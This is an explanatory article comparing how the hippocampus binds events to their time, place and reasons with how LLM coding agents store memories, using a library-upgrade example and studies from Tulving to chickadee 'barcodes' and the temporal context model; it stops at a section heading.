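# Binding memories to their context in brains and AI agents: when, where and why an event happened

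## What it means to bind a memory to its context

Episodic memory is memory of particular events and their circumstances, such as a conversation along with the room, the day and the other people present. Psychologists contrast it with semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts without the occasion on which a person learned them. The *event content* is what happened, and its *context* is the time, the place or source, the participants, the task and the reasons. *Binding* means storing the two with a lasting link that lets either bring back the other. In people and other mammals, binding depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe. Software engineers now face a similar problem with agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps or sessions. Agents keep written records of their past work, and these records can easily keep the event content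 but lose the context.

Suppose a coding agent looks after a company's web service. The service relies on a library, a package of ready-made code, and in March the agent tries to upgrade the library from version 2 to version 3. One test fails on one server. The agent goes back to version 2, everything works, and it saves the note "use version 2" for later. In June a developer asks for a feature that only version 3 offers. The agent searches its memory and finds the note.

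The line is accurate but nearly useless. It has no date, so the agent cannot tell whether the library's makers have fixed version 3 since. It names no place, so the agent cannot learn that version 3 ran without trouble on the other servers. It also gives no reason, and a failed test, a licensing problem or a manager's preference would each have led to the same three words.

Whether the decision still holds depends on conditions in June, which a note from March can't record. If the agent had the missing names of the test and the server, it could check by running the test again.

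Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) describes this predicament among human programmers. A newcomer who finds a past decision without its rationale can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. In the library case, the developer who accepts the decision gives up her feature, perhaps needlessly, and if she changes it, she may break the same server again. Cognitect warns that a team with enough unexplained decisions becomes afraid to change anything.

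Makers of coding agents have started to deal with part of this. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a logging convention that its coding assistant, Copilot, observes in one branch (a parallel copy of the code) but that the team later changes or never adopts. Copilot therefore stores each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it and, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory* documentation, checks those citations against the current branch before relying on the fact. In the public preview that GitHub (2026) announced in January, memories also expired after 28 days.

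Neither measure would help much with the library decision. The citation would probably point to the line in the project's settings that requests version 2. That line is still there in June, so the check succeeds, but the failed test appears nowhere in the code. Checking a citation can show that a fact is no longer true of the code, but not that the reason behind a true fact has lapsed. The 28-day limit would have deleted the note by the end of April, so the agent could repeat the March upgrade without seeing any record of the earlier problem.

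### Episodic and semantic memory

The distinction between the two kinds of memory goes back to the psychologist Endel Tulving. In 1971 he attended a conference in Pittsburgh where three groups spoke about "semantic memory", meaning the knowledge that lets people understand language. Tulving recalled in 1987 that it had seemed clear to him that this was not what psychologists had been studying since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments of 1885. He needed a name for the other kind, and took "episodic" from the word "nonepisodic" in a book by Stanley Munsat.

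In the 1972 chapter that followed, Tulving defined episodic memory as a system that receives and stores "information about temporally dated episodes or events" and about their relations in time and space. He defined semantic memory as organised knowledge of words and other symbols, their meanings, and the rules for handling them. His *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory* illustrates the difference with a person who can know that Lavoisier died by the guillotine in Paris during the French Revolution, and can remember a first visit to the Louvre. Renoult and Rugg point out in their review, *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, that semantic memory in the 1972 account keeps no record of how a person acquired its content. "Use version 2" likewise includes no record of how it was learned.

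In his 1983 book *Elements of Episodic Memory*, Tulving widened semantic memory to cover general knowledge of the world, proposed that episodic and semantic memory were functionally distinct systems, and put new emphasis on what remembering feels like. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) described the essence of episodic memory as the conjunction of self, subjectively sensed time and "autonoetic" awareness, the awareness a person has when reliving part of their own past. Many psychologists resisted the division into two systems, and some saw no need for it because a single memory, used in different ways, might explain the same results. Tulving had held since 1972 that the two kinds of memory interact, as Renoult and Rugg stress.

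Tulving's best evidence for a real division between episodic and semantic memory came from one man, K.C., who rode his motorcycle off the road in 1981, at the age of 30, and suffered extensive brain damage. K.C. could still play chess and explain the difference between stalagmites and stalactites. He knew that his parents owned a summer cottage, could find it on a map, and knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic, but he could not recall a single visit. Tulving collected descriptions of dramatic events from K.C.'s life and mixed them with invented events of a similar kind. The real events included a pub fight in which K.C. broke his arm and a chemical spill that forced more than 100,000 people from their homes for ten days. K.C. remembered none of the events, real or invented, and none felt familiar.

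K.C.'s case shows that old facts can survive when memory for every event is lost. It does not show which brain structure supports which kind of memory, because his injuries reached many regions and he also had great trouble learning new facts. Still, he knew about the cottage in roughly the way the June agent knows about the library.

Researchers often summarize episodic memory as memory for what happened, where and when. Tulving used this formula to describe what a century of laboratory work had left out, because experimenters had asked people what they remembered from a list but hardly ever where or when they had encountered it. In *The history of episodic memory*, Hoerl and McCormack (2024) argue that the formula is neither sufficient nor necessary to define episodic memory, because people know the dates and places of many events they never witnessed and vividly remember events they cannot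 date. They add that the much-quoted 1972 definition continues with a sentence that readers tend to drop, in which every stored event also has an "autobiographical reference" to the rememberer's own past.

Adding a timestamp to a line an agent has stored does not make it an episodic memory in Tulving's full sense. Here the term means only memory of particular events with their context, regardless of what the rememberer experiences. Pink and colleagues likewise focused on the functions of episodic memory when they argued in a 2025 position paper that long-running agents need it.

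The formula also has no place for "why". The closest element of the 1972 definition is the relation of events in time, which would preserve the fact that the test failed shortly before the agent went back to version 2. That is a good clue to the reason, but many other things also happened shortly before. In *Tell me why*, Morales-Calva and Leal (2024) call "why" the missing element of episodic memory, but they mean the emotion, novelty, reward or personal relevance that makes a person remember one event and forget another. In the library example, they would ask why the failed test was remembered, while the developer in June is asking what the failed test was a reason for.

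### Storing context, binding it and using it

Discussions of memory tend to run together three things that can fail separately.

Storing context only requires keeping the information somewhere. Suppose that in March the agent also held back a second library, on a different server, because of a licensing problem. Its memory might then contain two decisions, two servers and two reasons as six separate lines. All the context is there, but the agent could easily attach the licensing problem to the wrong library and give the developer the wrong reason for its decision. Binding prevents this by preserving which server and which reason belong to each decision.

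Researchers who study animal memory have had to design experiments around this difference. In *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Davies and Clayton (2024) distinguish three criteria for episodic-like memory. The animal must remember what happened, where and when (*content*), hold the three in a single representation (*structure*), and be able to use the information in ways that were not fixed when it was stored (*flexibility*).

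The classic subjects are scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes the original 1998 experiment. Hand-raised jays hid wax worms, which they like but which rot, and peanuts, which stay fresh. After 4 hours, the birds looked for worms. After 124 hours, birds that had learned that worms decay looked for peanuts instead, while birds that had only ever found fresh worms still looked for worms. The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so the birds could not find it by smell.

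That result shows that the jays remember content. To test structure, later experiments used hiding events that shared the same food and place and differed only in when they happened, and the jays still searched correctly. A bird that remembered facts about worms, trays and elapsed days separately should have confused these events. Other laboratories have since run what-where-when tests on rodents, primates, dogs and cuttlefish, but Davies and Clayton find that most of this work tests content, and that evidence for structure, which is much harder to show, remains scarce.

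Context may not help recall even when it is well bound to a memory. Tulving held that a stored trace is recalled only when it interacts with a suitable retrieval cue, a process he named "ecphory". The related principle of encoding specificity says that a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person stored at the time. An agent can fail in the same way. Its record of the March decision might hold the date, server, test and reason in one entry. In May the company retires the faulty server, and someone asks which past decisions depended on it. The server's name should serve as a *contextual cue*, a piece of context that leads back to the event. But if the search compares requests only with the entry's title, "library version", it will miss the entry.

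### The parts of the brain involved

Neurons, the brain's nerve cells, signal by *firing*, or sending brief electrical pulses to other neurons. Researchers learn what a neuron responds to by recording when it fires. For instance, a place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. According to a widely held view, a memory depends on a group of neurons across several brain regions that were active together during the event, and recall happens when a cue reactivates them together.

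The regions that matter most here lie in the medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the brain roughly level with the ears. Morales-Calva and Leal describe a hierarchy with two main routes into the hippocampus:

| Kind of information | First stage | Second stage | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What: objects and their qualities | Perirhinal cortex | Lateral entorhinal cortex | Hippocampus |
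| Where: places and surroundings | Parahippocampal cortex | Medial entorhinal cortex | Hippocampus |

Information about objects and information about surroundings thus pass through the *entorhinal cortex* to the hippocampus, where they come together. No route for information about time has been mapped as well. This scheme simplifies the anatomy, since all these areas are connected with one another and recall also draws on frontal and parietal regions.

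Damage to the hippocampus gives some idea of what it contributes. Davies and Clayton recount the case of Clive Wearing, a musician who effectively lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can still hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds and cannot imagine his future.

### How an agent keeps its records

A language model by itself retains nothing from one session to the next. It works from its *context window*, the text it can process at one time, which includes its instructions, the recent conversation and the results of its tools. An agent must keep anything older either in this window or in an *external memory*, a file or database that it searches and writes to.

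Engineers often use "context" to mean whatever text is in the model's input. In memory research it means the circumstances of an event, and Renoult and Rugg note that this can mean either the circumstances in which a person learned something or the cues around them when they retrieve it. From here on, "context" alone means the circumstances of an event, and "context window" means the model's input. A context window may hold a hundred pages of text but nothing about the context of a decision, such as when or why the agent chose version 2.

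Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the working of such an agent as two equations:

*aₜ* = π(*xₜ*, *R*(*Mₜ*, *xₜ*), *gₜ*)

*Mₜ₊₁* = *U*(*Mₜ*, *xₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ*, *rₜ*)

At step *t* the agent receives an input *xₜ*, such as the developer's request. The function *R* reads from the memory *Mₜ*, and the language model, π, chooses an action *aₜ* based on the input, the retrieved records and its goals *gₜ*. Then *U* updates the memory, using the action, the feedback *oₜ* from the environment and any reward-like signal *rₜ*. *U* handles storing and binding, and *R* handles cueing. In this notation *R* uses only the memory and the current input, so any contextual cue has to come from the input or from something the agent derives from it. The raw input is often a poor cue. Du observes that a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two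 sessions ago, but the sentence most similar to the question is probably something else.

The usual search measures similarity. A neural network converts each piece of text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and is trained so that texts with related meanings get nearby lists. The system compares the request's embedding *q* with the embedding *d* of every stored record, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The few records that score best go into the context window. This method scales to millions of records and works well even when the request and the record use different words for the same thing, but Du notes that it cannot answer what caused what. A request about upgrading the library will find "use version 2", but it may well miss a March entry containing only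 a server name and a timeout error, even though that entry is the reason for the decision.

The form of the records also affects what the search can find. A *raw log* keeps each step as it happened, with its time. An *extracted fact* is a general statement that a model derives from the log. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent concludes that the user prefers day before month. This loses little, because nobody will need the three dates. Repeated summarising is riskier. In another example from the survey, an agent handles 50 interactions a day and condenses its history at least three times in a week. By the third pass, the summary has lost an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly. Du recommends keeping the raw records in an external store alongside any summary.

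That would help with the library decision, but only partly. The log from March has separate entries for an upgrade, hundreds of lines of test output, one failure on one server, and a return to version 2. All the context is stored, but nothing in the log binds the failure to the return unless the agent wrote down at the time that one caused the other. Without that note, the agent has to guess in June why it went back.

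## How the hippocampus joins an event to its context

The hippocampus links an event to its context, often after a single experience. The agent's log from March lacks this kind of link. Experiments on patients, mice and birds support much of the textbook account of how the hippocampus forms it, but recordings from single neurons in people fit that account less well.

### The route through the hippocampus

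Suppose a woman meets Anna in a café in Rome and they talk about work. Signals about Anna reach the hippocampus by the "what" route, and signals about the café by the "where" route. Both then pass through several small regions inside the hippocampus, of which the *dentate gyrus* and *CA3* matter most here.

The first stage is the dentate gyrus, which gives similar events distinct neural codes, a process called *pattern separation*. If the woman returns to the café a week later to meet someone else, the new input will be much like the old one, and a network that stored both unchanged would probably confuse them. The dentate gyrus has many neurons but only a few fire at any time, so two similar inputs tend to activate quite different sets.

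CA3 receives the separated code, along with a direct input from the entorhinal cortex. Its neurons also send many connections to one another, and connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. An event therefore leaves a group of CA3 neurons that excite each other. When the woman next sees the café, the direct input activates part of the group, and the connections within the group activate the rest. This is *pattern completion*, the recovery of a whole stored pattern from part of it. *Pattern separation and pattern completion* points out that any part of the memory can trigger recall of the whole.

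A toy network shows why separation has to come before storage. Let *wᵢⱼ* be 1 if neurons *i* and *j* fired together in any stored event and 0 if they did not, and let *xⱼ* be 1 while neuron *j* is firing. Neuron *i* fires when

Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ xⱼ* ≥ 2

If a network stores one event in neurons 1 to 4, a cue that activates neurons 1 and 2 gives neurons 3 and 4 an input of 2 each, so they fire and the network recalls the whole event. If the network also stores a second event in neurons 3 to 6, the same cue activates 3 and 4, which then give neurons 5 and 6 an input of 2 each, and the network recalls the two events mixed together. If the second event used neurons 5 to 8 instead, the cue would recall only the first. Overlap causes the same problem in real networks, although they have far more neurons, connections of varying strength, and inhibitory cells that limit how many neurons fire.

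The completed pattern travels from CA3 through another region, CA1, and the entorhinal cortex back to the parts of the cortex that were active during the original event. Researchers call the return of an event's context *reinstatement*, and many also use the word for the return of its content.

### A pointer instead of a copy

In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed their *indexing theory*, in which the hippocampus stores only a pointer to the cortical patterns that were active together during an event, much as a book's index gives page numbers rather than the text. The content of the event, such as Anna's face, the look of the café and the meaning of the conversation, stays in the cortical regions that processed it. A cue reactivates the index, which then reactivates those cortical patterns.

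Such a scheme would explain how the hippocampus, a fairly small structure, can store an event in one go, because it would only have to link patterns that the cortex can already produce.

If the theory is right, a person who loses the hippocampus should still know Anna and still recognise a café, but should be unable to link the two. Recall should also reactivate parts of an event that nobody asked about. The index need not resemble the event.

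### What hippocampal damage takes away

In 1953, a surgeon treated a patient known as H.M. for epilepsy by removing much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form new memories and had lost some recent ones, yet he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and semantic memory (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*). The surgeon had removed more than the hippocampus, so this case alone doesn't show what the hippocampus itself contributes.

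Damage early in life allows a cleaner comparison between memory for events and knowledge of facts. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They had severe trouble remembering daily events, but had attended ordinary schools and learned language and facts to a nearly normal level.

In *A Rapid, Hippocampus-Dependent, Item-Memory Signal that Initiates Context Memory in Humans*, Horner, Gadian and colleagues (2012) tested binding directly in 17 patients and 14 healthy people. A shortage of oxygen early in life had left the patients with hippocampi about 31% smaller on average, but their literacy, numeracy and IQ were similar to the healthy group's. Everyone studied words, each shown over a picture of a scene. Later they judged whether a word was old or new and, if they called it old, chose its scene from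 three.

The patients recognised the words nearly as well as the healthy group, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they chose the scene that had appeared with each word only 33.1% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 54.9% for the healthy group. People with smaller hippocampi also tended to do slightly worse on the words themselves (p = 0.08), so the hippocampus may also contribute a little to item memory.

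Horner and colleagues also timed the brain's responses by recording the magnetic fields that its activity produces. A first signal distinguished old words from new 300 to 350 milliseconds after the word appeared, and it was as strong in patients as in healthy people. A second, at 350 to 400 milliseconds, was missing in the patients. It took until 500 to 600 milliseconds for the healthy group's signals to differ according to whether they would go on to choose the right scene. This order is consistent with pattern completion, in which the cortex recognises the word, this activates the hippocampus, and the scene is recalled last.

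### Recalling an event whole

Pattern completion in CA3 should depend on connections that strengthen during learning, and many of these connections need a molecule called the NMDA receptor to do so. In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues reported on mice that lacked these receptors in CA3. The mice learned to find a hidden platform in a pool as well as ordinary mice did, as long as all the landmarks around the pool stayed in place. When the experimenters removed most of the landmarks, ordinary mice still found the platform, but the altered mice had trouble. The altered mice's place cells also fired less steadily when landmarks disappeared. The mice had evidently stored the memory but needed nearly all of the original scene to retrieve it.

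People recall events in a way that suggests the same process. Horner and Burgess (2013), in *The Associative Structure of Memory for Multi-Element Events*, asked 13 people to imagine 24 events, each made up of a place, a famous person and an object, such as Barack Obama buying a pencil case in a supermarket. Later they gave one element and asked for the other two. If memory held three unrelated links, success with one element would say nothing about success with the other. For a person who recalls element B from cue A with probability *P*_AB, and element C with probability *P*_AC, the share of events in which both answers are right or both are wrong would then be

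*D* = *P*_AB · *P*_AC + (1 − *P*_AB)(1 − *P*_AC)

This formula gave an average of about 0.62 on the first test of each event, but the actual figure was 0.89. People mostly remembered both of the other elements or neither.

That could happen simply because people pay more attention to some events than to others. Horner and Burgess (2014), in *Pattern Completion in Multielement Event Engrams*, therefore had people learn each event as separate pairs, with place and person, person and object, and place and object shown on different trials. A lapse of attention on one trial should then affect only that pair. People still tended to remember or forget an event's elements together, but only when they had learned all three pairs.

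Horner, Bisby and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for holistic episodic recollection via hippocampal pattern completion*, repeated this with 26 people in a brain scanner. Half of the 36 events were closed loops of three elements, in which every element had been paired with every other. The other half were chains of four elements, which were also learned as three pairs. During the test, a participant might see the place and have to pick the person from six names, with no mention of the object. Even so, the brain region that responded to objects was more active for closed loops than for chains, and the equivalent held for places and people. Participants who showed more of this activity for the unmentioned element also showed more activity in the hippocampus.

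In *Holistic Recollection via Pattern Completion Involves Hippocampal Subfield CA3*, another team ran the same task on 30 people, using a stronger scanner that could distinguish the hippocampus's small regions. The effect was associated with activity in CA3 and, less clearly, with activity in the dentate gyrus, as the textbook account predicts.

These results fit indexing theory well, but they do not require an index. In a closed loop, the place can bring back the object directly or through the person, and Horner and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulated network that had learned only pairs. Each element in their experiment also belonged to only one event, so pairs were enough. Pairs are not enough when events share people and places, which happens constantly in ordinary life.

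### A separate code for each hidden seed

Food-hiding birds have this problem because they make many similar memories in one place. In *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024) recorded 4,366 units (signals they attributed to separate neurons) in the hippocampus of five black-capped chickadees. The birds hid sunflower seeds in an arena 76 centimetres square with 128 covered holes. In a typical session, a bird hid around a hundred seeds, retrieved about as many, and lifted covers hundreds of other times just to look.

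More than half of the neurons were place cells, but while a bird was hiding a seed, most of the excitatory neurons went quiet. A typical one fired above its average rate for only 7% of the seeds, but when it did, its bursts were often among the largest recorded from it. Each seed therefore had its own sparse pattern of activity across the hippocampus, which Chettih and colleagues call a *barcode*.

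On a scale where the patterns from two ordinary visits to the same hole have a similarity of 1, two occasions of hiding a seed in the same hole scored about 4.5. When the bird hid seeds in neighbouring holes, 5 centimetres apart, the patterns were no more alike than place cells alone would make them. The barcode came back when the bird retrieved the seed (3.0), more weakly when it lifted the cover to look (1.6), and hardly at all when it only landed there (0.55).

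The barcode carries something about the particular occasion as well as the place. If it were only a code for "hiding a seed in hole 40", every seed hidden in that hole would produce the same barcode. But the barcodes at one hole became less alike with each further seed the bird hid there, and the passage of time did not account for the change. The activity during a retrieval also matched the most recent hiding at that hole better than earlier or later ones, even when the two were 45 minutes apart. Barcodes from the same hole still remained much more alike than barcodes from different holes.

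Chettih and colleagues compare barcodes to the hash codes used in computer programs, which are short, seemingly random labels that identify a piece of data without resembling it. This is very close to what Teyler and DiScenna had in mind. The place cells did not change when a bird hid a seed nearby. The same neurons took part in both codes, so they can apparently support both a stable map and a set of one-off labels.

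The recordings cannot show that a chickadee needs the barcode to find its seed, because the researchers observed the neurons without interfering with them. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, note that the barcode appeared only once the bird had reached the hole, so it does not seem to have guided the bird there. They take this as a sign of cued recall, in which seeing the hole brings back the memory. They acknowledge, however, that the method could have missed earlier activity, because the researchers averaged over many retrievals, and a barcode that appeared at a different moment each time would have disappeared in the average.

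### The dispute over human neurons

Doctors place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe of some patients with severe epilepsy for about a week to look for the source of their seizures. Fine wires at the tips of these electrodes can record single neurons. Researchers used these recordings to discover *concept cells*, which respond to one person or thing in almost any form. One such neuron might fire for different photographs of Jennifer Aniston and for her written or spoken name.

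Many hippocampal neurons in rats and monkeys change their response when the surroundings or the task change. Human concept cells might do this too. If so, a neuron that responds to Anna would fire differently for Anna in Rome and Anna in Paris.

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) taught nine patients short stories. Each session used four stories, two about each of two familiar people or, in some sessions, two familiar places. Every story included a time, a place, a person and an action. In one, the narrator travels to the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, runs into Jackie Chan, and gets a compliment on a colourful shirt. The patients heard and retold each story 10 to 15 times.

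The team recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, about half of them single neurons and the rest mixtures of a few neurons that the wires could not separate. Of these, 33 responded to one of the two people or places, and only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories. None of the other 704 distinguished the stories. During retelling, when the patients saw no picture of the person, none of the 22 responsive units that the team could follow distinguished the stories. The researchers then trained a program on the combined activity of all the neurons in a session. It identified the person the patient was seeing 84% of the time, but it identified the story only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

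In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) used a different task and recorded more neurons. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, in the parahippocampal and entorhinal cortex as well as the hippocampus and amygdala. The context on each of 300 trials was one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient read the question, saw two of four pictures one after the other, and said which picture fitted the question better.

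The activity of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and that of 200 on the question. A context neuron might fire for every picture after "Older?" and for none after the other questions. Some neurons depended on both, such as one that always fired for a hamburger but more strongly after "Last seen in real life?". Only 50 showed *conjunctive coding*, meaning that they responded to a particular picture combined with a particular question, though chance would have produced about three. One of these 50 fired only for a train, and only when the question was about brightness.

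If separate neurons represent the picture and the question, something has to link them. Bausch and colleagues found a possible link between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus. When a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, question neurons in the hippocampus on the same side of the brain tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and persisted afterwards, as one would expect if the task had strengthened a connection. They did not find the reverse pattern, from picture neurons in the hippocampus to question neurons in the entorhinal cortex. The evidence is much thinner than the study's headline number of neurons suggests, because it comes from 40 pairs of neurons in six sessions with four patients. Only three of those sessions, from two patients, showed a clear effect on their own.

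Both teams found that most human neurons that respond to a person or a picture do so in any context (97% for Rey and colleagues, 88% for Bausch and colleagues). Neurons that respond to a specific combination of person or picture and context are rare. Both teams conclude that people remember Anna in Rome mainly because neurons for Anna and neurons for Rome fire together.

But only Bausch and colleagues found the context neurons that this explanation needs. In their patients, the firing of 9.4% of hippocampal neurons depended on the question. If anything close to that share had responded to the setting of a story, a few dozen of the 737 units in Rey and colleagues' study should have distinguished the stories. Rey and colleagues had far fewer trials and about 35 units per session, so they could have missed weak effects. Still, they could not identify the story from all the neurons they recorded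 at once, which counts somewhat against the idea of firing together.

The most likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of context. Patients need a question such as "Bigger?" to know what to do with the next picture, so they have to keep it in mind while the picture is on the screen. The waterfalls don't affect how anyone looks at Jackie Chan. Psychologists call the question *interactive* context and the waterfalls *independent* context.

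The referees of the later study pressed this point in its published *Peer Review File*. One asked whether the supposed context neurons might just reflect attention to size or price, and objected that the task did not explicitly test memory. Bausch and colleagues replied that the neurons already distinguished the questions before any picture appeared, and that the activity returned during the pictures and lasted until the patient decided. They also showed that both question and picture were easier to decode from the neurons' activity on trials with correct answers. They eventually limited their claim to interactive context, so their result bears most directly on memory for the current task, and much less on memory for where and when something happened.

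Another referee noted that the team had chosen the pictures, but not the questions, because neurons responded to them. The ratio of 597 to 200 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the brain is devoted to content and how much to context.

### What separate coding gains and loses

Separate coding requires fewer neurons. To cover every combination of four pictures and five questions, a brain needs nine groups of neurons if it codes pictures and questions separately, and 20 if each combination has its own group. For a thousand people and a thousand places, separate coding needs two thousand groups instead of a million. It also makes it easy to generalise. Whatever the woman learns about Anna in Rome is available when she meets Anna in Paris, because the same neurons fire. Rey and colleagues speculate that this independence from context may underlie distinctively human abilities.

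The cost appears when events overlap. Say the woman has had three meetings:

- Anna, in Rome, about work
- Anna, in Paris, about a holiday
- Ben, in Rome, about a holiday

Now she tries to recall what she and Anna talked about in Rome. If her memory consists only of links between pairs of items, work is linked to both Anna and Rome from the first meeting. But the holiday is also linked to Anna, from the second meeting, and to Rome, from the third, so the links support both answers equally. She needs something that belongs to the first meeting alone, such as a conjunctive neuron or a barcode.

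People can answer questions like this, though imperfectly, so the human brain presumably has some such code. A small number of conjunctive neurons may be enough. Bausch and colleagues found them most often in the hippocampus, where they made up 2.3% of the neurons. Neither team could tell which recording wires were in the dentate gyrus or CA3, where the textbook account suggests conjunctive neurons would be.

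The method used in both patient studies could also miss a barcode like the chickadee's, which changes from one seed to the next, even at the same hole. The patients of Rey and colleagues went through each story at least ten times, and those of Bausch and colleagues saw each picture with each question about 30 times. Both teams looked for neurons that responded consistently across the repetitions, so a neuron that marked a single occasion would have looked like noise.

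Other researchers have tested single occasions by asking patients to imagine unique episodes and recall them later. They reported neurons in the hippocampus that were active when a patient imagined and later recalled one episode, but not the others. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that with only one trial for each episode, it is unclear how reliable the match is, and that the patients may simply have thought of the same person or object twice. They also note that the patients never had to use context to tell two episodes apart. These are fair objections, though Quian Quiroga also worked on the story study and has long defended the view that it supports. A convincing experiment would use overlapping events like the three meetings, and compare each moment of recall with the one occasion it refers to, as the chickadee study did.

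### Whether old memories still need the hippocampus

If the hippocampus holds an index, the standard theory of consolidation implies that the index is needed only temporarily. In this theory, the hippocampus links the parts of a new memory while the cortex gradually builds its own direct links between them, and eventually the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. This would explain why patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe often lose recent memories but keep older ones. Some brain-imaging studies also find that the hippocampus is less active, and the cortex more active, when people recall older memories.

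H.M.'s case is difficult for this view to explain. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he knew he had had a birthday party years before his operation but could not say where it took place or who had come, so the fact had survived without its context. Such cases led other researchers to *multiple trace theory*, which holds that episodic memory always requires the hippocampus, that each recall creates another trace, and that what survives hippocampal damage is a semantic remnant of the original memory.

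Andrew Yonelinas and colleagues proposed *contextual binding theory* in 2019. In this theory, the hippocampus binds items to contexts, and any memory that depends on such a bond needs the hippocampus, however old it is. Under the theory, memories do not move to the cortex over time, and people forget mainly because later events with similar contexts interfere with earlier ones. Sleep helps memory because a sleeper has few new experiences to cause interference. In the standard theory, sleep helps by moving memories to the cortex.

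Much of the disagreement is about what counts as remembering an old event. A man who has told the story of his wedding fifty times can repeat it as he would any other fact. After losing his hippocampus, he will seem to have kept the memory if he is tested only on the story, but may turn out to have lost it if he is asked where his sister was sitting. Contextual binding theory predicts this pattern. The standard theory has trouble explaining it unless the details were lost through damage outside the hippocampus, which is possible with a lesion as large as H.M.'s.

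Evidence from healthy brains supports a lasting role for the hippocampus in memory less strongly than it first seems to. Several imaging studies find the hippocampus just as active for remote memories as for recent ones. But people who recall an old event in a scanner are also forming a new memory of recalling it, which would activate the hippocampus anyway. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also cite concept cells, which respond to familiar people from the first trial of an experiment, as evidence for a lasting role. However, recognising a familiar person is not the same as remembering an event, and a neuron can be active without being necessary for memory.

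Studies of brain damage are therefore the most important evidence, and on the whole they favour contextual binding theory for memory of an event's circumstances. The facts a person learned from the event can remain after damage to the hippocampus, as H.M.'s knowledge of his party did.

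## How the brain records when and where an event happened

The hippocampus can bind an event to its time and place only if some neurons represent that time and place. Time is harder to study than place, because no sense organ detects it and an experimenter can return an animal to the same place repeatedly but not to the same moment. Psychologists had a mathematical model of how memory could record time years before anyone found neurons that might do it, and researchers still use that model to interpret neural recordings.

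### A context that changes with every word

In a *free recall* experiment, people see or hear a list of words, one at a time, and then say as many as they can in any order. They usually remember the last few words best (the *recency effect*). After recalling one word, they also tend to recall another from nearby in the list (the *contiguity effect*). Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, analysed six large data sets and found that people were about three times as likely to move to an adjacent word as to a remote one. When they moved to an adjacent word, they were about twice as likely to choose the next word in the list as the previous one, and they recalled it faster.

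An older explanation of the recency and contiguity effects relied on a short-term store that holds a few words at once. The last words of the list are still in the store when recall begins, and neighbouring words become linked because they were in the store together. Sixteen seconds of arithmetic after the list removes most of the recency effect, presumably by emptying the store. But if people also do arithmetic between every two words, which should keep neighbours from being in the store together, the recency effect returns and the contiguity effect survives, with the same preference for moving forward through the list.

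Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, proposed the *temporal context model* to explain both effects with one mechanism, a slowly changing internal state. Howard (2022), in *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations*, traces this idea back to learning theory in the 1950s. Random noise changed the state in the earlier models, but in the temporal context model the words themselves change it.

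The model describes the context at step *i* as a vector, or list of numbers, *tᵢ*:

*tᵢ* = ρ *tᵢ₋₁* + β *tᵢ*ᴵᴺ

Here *tᵢ*ᴵᴺ is whatever the new word brings to mind from the person's earlier experience. "Boat" might bring back water and a particular holiday. The number β sets how strongly this enters the context, and ρ sets how much of the previous context remains. ρ takes the value that keeps the length of *tᵢ* at 1. Memory then links each word to the context present when the person studied it.

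To compare two contexts, the model multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results (the dot product, written with a dot). The answer is 1 for identical contexts and 0 for contexts with nothing in common. If the words in the list are unrelated, each new input has nothing in common with the context so far, and the length stays at 1 when ρ² + β² = 1. Suppose β is 0.6. Then ρ is 0.8, and the similarity of two successive contexts is

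*tᵢ* · *tᵢ₋₁* = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

Each further step multiplies the similarity by 0.8, so contexts *k* steps apart have a similarity of 0.8ᵏ. That is 0.64 after two steps, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten.

The recency effect follows directly. A person who starts recalling straight after the list has only the current context as a cue. The last word's context matches it with a strength of 1, the word before has 0.8, and the word before that has 0.64. The words then compete, and a word with strength *aᵢ* wins with probability

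*Pᵢ* = exp(2*aᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(2*aⱼ*/τ)

A smaller τ gives a bigger advantage to the strongest word. With τ at 0.25 and a list of 12 words, the last word has a 77% chance of being recalled first, and the one before it has a 16% chance. Howard and Kahana's best fit to real data had nearly the same τ but a β of about 0.4, so their participants' context changed more slowly than in this example.

The same numbers explain the effect of arithmetic. Suppose a period of arithmetic changes the context as much as five words would. If the arithmetic comes only after the last word, that word's strength falls to 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the previous word's falls to 0.8⁶, or 0.26, so the two differ little. If there is also arithmetic between the words, the previous word is 11 steps back and its strength is only 0.09, compared with 0.33 for the last word, which stands out again.

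### Why recall tends to move forward

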